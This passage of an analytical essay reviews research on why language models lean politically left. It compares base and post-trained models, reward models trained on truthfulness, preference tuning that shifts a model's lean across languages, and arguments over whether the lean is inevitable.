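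One reason is that the items frame similar subjects differently. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Compass item that people who refuse available work should not expect support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with a survey item that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Many voters hold both views. Academic items are better tested and documented, but no small set of items can avoid this problem completely.

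A base model's score near zero is weak evidence of neutrality, as Rozado's near-random base models also showed. These results are therefore weak evidence against Meta's view that the lean came from internet text, even though such a lean should already be present in the base models. Llama 2 7B's base model looked moderately left-wing with one opening and strongly right-wing with another. The researchers also discarded about a third of all responses because the classifier was unsure of them.

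A base model may also express many different political views that cancel out on average. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gave 84 sentence openings to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model continued a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation as if writing for the foundation, and one about the American Civil Liberties Union as if writing as a member. It called Medicare for All a disaster and abortion access a right. The tuned version described both organisations from the outside and listed arguments for and against.

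Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may be an artefact of forced choice. But forced choice, like the word limit in *The Washington Post*'s test, can't explain why models usually pick the left. Faulborn and colleagues, who used mostly free-text answers, also found the lean in tuned models.

The data explanation and the post-training explanation can both be right. Suppose a base model gives the left-wing answer to a question 55 per cent of the time and the right-wing answer 45 per cent of the time. If left-wing answers score −1 and right-wing answers +1, its average is −0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero when answers are noisy. If post-training makes the model consistently give its more common answer, the score becomes −1. Post-training would then have made the lean visible, but the original text would have determined its direction. OLMo 3 fits this pattern, since its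 tuned versions took the base model's positions more strongly. It also fits a simpler account in which the one-sided example answers caused the change, and the published data can't show which account is right.

Studies of other kinds of bias differ on how much later tuning contributes. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven base models and their tuned versions which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. Six of the base models were close to neutral between countries. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base model showed no significant preference for or against China, despite being trained on much Chinese text, but its tuned version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences their test did not detect. By contrast, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that post-training only modestly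 changed social stereotypes that models had acquired earlier.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) cites a study in which 18 models preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and did so more strongly after post-training. Meta's sentence about internet data does not mention post-training.

### Rewarding truthful answers

Developers often use a *reward model*, a network that scores replies, to decide which behaviour to strengthen in an assistant. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models favour one political side. It used 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, one left-wing and one right-wing, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three published reward models, trained on human preferences, all gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average.

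Human preferences could carry the raters' politics, so the researchers next trained reward models on truth alone. They started from Pythia base models in three sizes and used four collections of true and false statements:

- facts about people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia
- school-style science questions
- questions designed to draw out false answers
- simple facts and falsehoods that language models had written

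They found political content in about 2 per cent of one of these collections and less than 1 per cent of the others, and removed it. Reward models trained on the remaining data still preferred the left-wing statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and the preference was usually stronger in larger models.

The reward models scored left-wing statements higher on climate, energy and trade unions, but right-wing statements higher on taxation. These results don't fit neatly with the explanation that left-wing statements are truer. Whether taxes should be lower is mostly a question of values, so a model that had learned only to recognise truth should have shown no preference on that topic.

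Fulay and colleagues also tested whether style explained the left lean. For example, false statements and right-wing statements might both use more negative words. A simple model given only short word sequences reproduced the lean on the machine-written facts but not on the other three collections. Style therefore explains little of the result, and the researchers leave the cause open.

The left-wing preference may come from the base model, Pythia. Ceron and colleagues counted more than twice as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in its training data. Truthfulness training may have brought out an association the model had already learned. One could test this by training the same reward models with the "true" and "false" labels shuffled. If they still preferred left-wing statements, the truth of the training statements would not be the cause.

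There is good evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. For a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored forms of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored forms of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Christian and colleagues found similar differences in the base models and in reward models they trained themselves on identical data.

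The Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher, which suggests a left lean, but they also ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, which suggests a right lean, so these values do not line up with left and right. Still, the finding means that a political lean that appears during post-training may have started earlier.

### Moving the lean on purpose

Developers can change a model's political lean fairly easily. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) made left-wing and right-wing versions of Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, and of Llama 3.1 8B. They used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

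The researchers took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos and asked the model whether it agreed with each, with the answer options in both orders. This gave 20,000 examples for each version. For the left-wing version, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones, and for the right-wing version it was the reverse. Because half the preferred answers were "agree" and half "disagree", a model could not succeed just by agreeing more often.

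Weeber and colleagues then tested both models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on the 239 statements that Ceron and colleagues also used. The models' positions moved in the intended direction on most issues and by similar amounts in all five languages, although every training example was in English. The shift to the right was larger, since the models had started on the left and had more room to move that way. The only significant difference between languages was in the right-wing Llama's position on the welfare state.

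The shift was weaker in free text. When the researchers asked for opinionated summaries on four policy issues, nearly all the versions still leaned left, including most of the right-wing ones, though these leaned left the least. A developer who tuned a model until its questionnaire score reached zero might therefore still get free text that leans left.

The experiment shows that a modest amount of English training material can shift a model's political lean in several languages at once. Ordinary post-training, most of it in English, could plausibly shift political positions in every language without anyone intending it, but the experiment doesn't show that it has. Feng and colleagues shifted models' leans through further pre-training, and Weeber and colleagues did so through preference tuning, so both stages can change a lean. Neither experiment shows which stage produced the lean models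 have at release. Weeber and colleagues say they cannot offer a causal explanation because developers disclose too little about how they train their models.

The ease of tuning does bear on the third explanation, deliberate choice. If 20,000 examples can shift a model's political lean, a developer who leaves a known lean in place has, in a sense, chosen to keep it, whatever first caused it. But deliberate choices don't always work. Grok, which xAI advertises as unbiased, scored slightly right of centre in Khetan and Khetan's role-play test but furthest left in the later survey of American readers.

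### Is a left lean inevitable?

A different argument holds that developers cannot remove the lean without making their models worse. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, starts from the common aim of making models helpful, harmless and honest, and reasons roughly as follows:

1. Post-training gives models values, so it can't be politically neutral.
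2. In practice, "harmless" means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion. These goals overlap with progressive ideas of inclusion and fairness.
3. "Honest" means following the best evidence, and the denial of climate change or of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right.
4. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, and developers' guidelines don't include these.
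5. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left, and those who call this a bias are arguing against safety training.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the third is right about factual questions such as whether people are changing the climate.

The second premise depends on how a developer defines harm. Meta bases its Llama Guard filter on a list of hazards drawn up with the industry group MLCommons. The list includes violent crime, child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction, and a person doesn't have to be progressive to want a model to refuse help with these. It also includes hate speech, where left and right disagree about the boundary, so Hagendorff's point has some merit there. But a model can follow the whole list without leaning left or right on questions such as corporate tax.

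Avoiding harm doesn't settle most value disputes either. On abortion, one side points to harm to the woman and the other to harm to the foetus. On policing, one side worries about suspects and the other about victims. Telling a model to be "harmless" doesn't specify whose harm counts or how much.

Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that honesty pushes models to the left. But their reward models favored the right on taxation, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the leftward lean is necessary, and they did not establish that truth caused the lean. Hagendorff's fourth premise describes current guidelines. Developers could add loyalty or authority to those guidelines, so the premise explains at most why models lean left now.

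The conclusion is that harmless and honest models must lean, so a single such model without a lean would refute it. GPT-4 had extensive safety training and still came out near the centre in Faulborn and colleagues' free-text test. Tam's tuned Llama listed arguments on both sides, and Gemini did so in almost all its answers to *The Washington Post*. Hagendorff would reply that neutrality means indifference to harm, or giving false claims the same weight as true ones. That objection applies to a model that treats vaccine denial as one reasonable view among others, but not to one that states the facts about a carbon tax and then explains why people who accept them still disagree.

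A weaker version of the argument still holds. Models that present both sides in free text may still lean left under forced choice, as GPT-4 did in Rozado's tests, and developers' particular definition of harm may be part of the reason. The lean is therefore likely a side effect of current practice, which developers can change.

### Why comparing model families cannot settle the cause

A left lean shared by released models does not show whether training data or later tuning caused it. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), all the models tested scored in the left-libertarian quarter, with little variation. The paper suggests that they draw on similar, politically tilted data. But the same pattern would appear if the models had similar post-training or responded to the test in the same way.

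Closed data are the most basic obstacle, because nobody can count the left-wing and right-wing documents in a training set without access to the text. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta a score of zero for naming the largest public datasets behind its models. Meta does disclose that Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Maverick on about 22 trillion, so even two models from the same family, released on the same day, had different training.

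Where developers do publish their data, the sources overlap. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo shares seven datasets with SmolLM3 and seven with Marin 8B, two other open models. Results from two families that share this much data are closer to one independent observation than two. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because their data do not overlap, but the political positions in the training text were still very similar. Comparing model families can show the effect of training data only if the data differ, and text from the English-language web may not differ enough.

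Developers also train some models to imitate others. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick partly to imitate a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and Google trained Gemma 3 to imitate a teacher model. A student model can pick up its teacher's political lean even if its own web text is balanced. If several developers use answers from the same few assistants as training examples, one company's post-training choices become part of another's training data, which makes it harder to separate the effects of training data from those of later tuning.

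Finally, developers change many things at once. Between Llama 3 and Llama 4, Meta more than doubled the training data, included ten times as many tokens in languages other than English, adopted a new network design, trained on images from the start and rebuilt its post-training. It also used older Llama models to judge its example answers and discarded more than half as too easy. Meta reports that strongly slanted replies fell by half, and any of these changes could have contributed. Feng and colleagues also had more than one possible explanation for their finding that BERT models scored as more authoritarian than GPT models. They suggested that the older BERT models had learned more from books and the newer GPT models more from the web, which is more liberal, but said that human feedback in the later GPT models could also be responsible.

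### What matched text and multimodal models could add

Comparing a text model with a multimodal one partly avoids these problems if the two models share a starting point. How much the comparison can show depends on how the developer added images. Meta's *Llama 4* contrasts two methods. In the older one, the developer freezes the language network and attaches separate parts for images. A typed question with no picture then passes through the same language weights as before, so the political answers should not change. Any shift when a picture is present must come from the picture or the added parts.

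In the newer method, which Llama 4 uses, one network learns from text and images together. This could also change the model's answers to text-only questions, because image captions and picture-heavy web pages may have a different political balance from plain text. To measure the effect, the developer would have to train a matching model on text alone.

Extra training on an existing text model, as with Qwen3-VL, lies between the two. A researcher would need a third model that received the same amount of extra training on text alone. Otherwise, the researcher could attribute a shift to images when any additional training could have caused it.

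The most informative design would cross images with post-training. Suppose that a developer released four versions of one model, and that they had these economic scores on the same typed questionnaire:

| | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| After identical post-training | −2.5 | −2.6 |

In this invented example, post-training changes the score by 2.0 points and images change it by 0.1, whichever is added first. If the bottom right score were −1.5 instead, images would have weakened the effect of post-training. In that case, testing only the finished assistants could not show whether the difference already existed in the base models.

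Existing releases rarely let researchers separate the effects of post-training from those of image training. Falcon 2's main training text is public, but its developer also trained the only instruction-tuned version on images. Open projects such as OLMo are better placed to test all four combinations of post-training and image training, since they control and publish every stage. They could also vary the balance of political text in the same experiment, which would directly test Meta's claim about internet training data.
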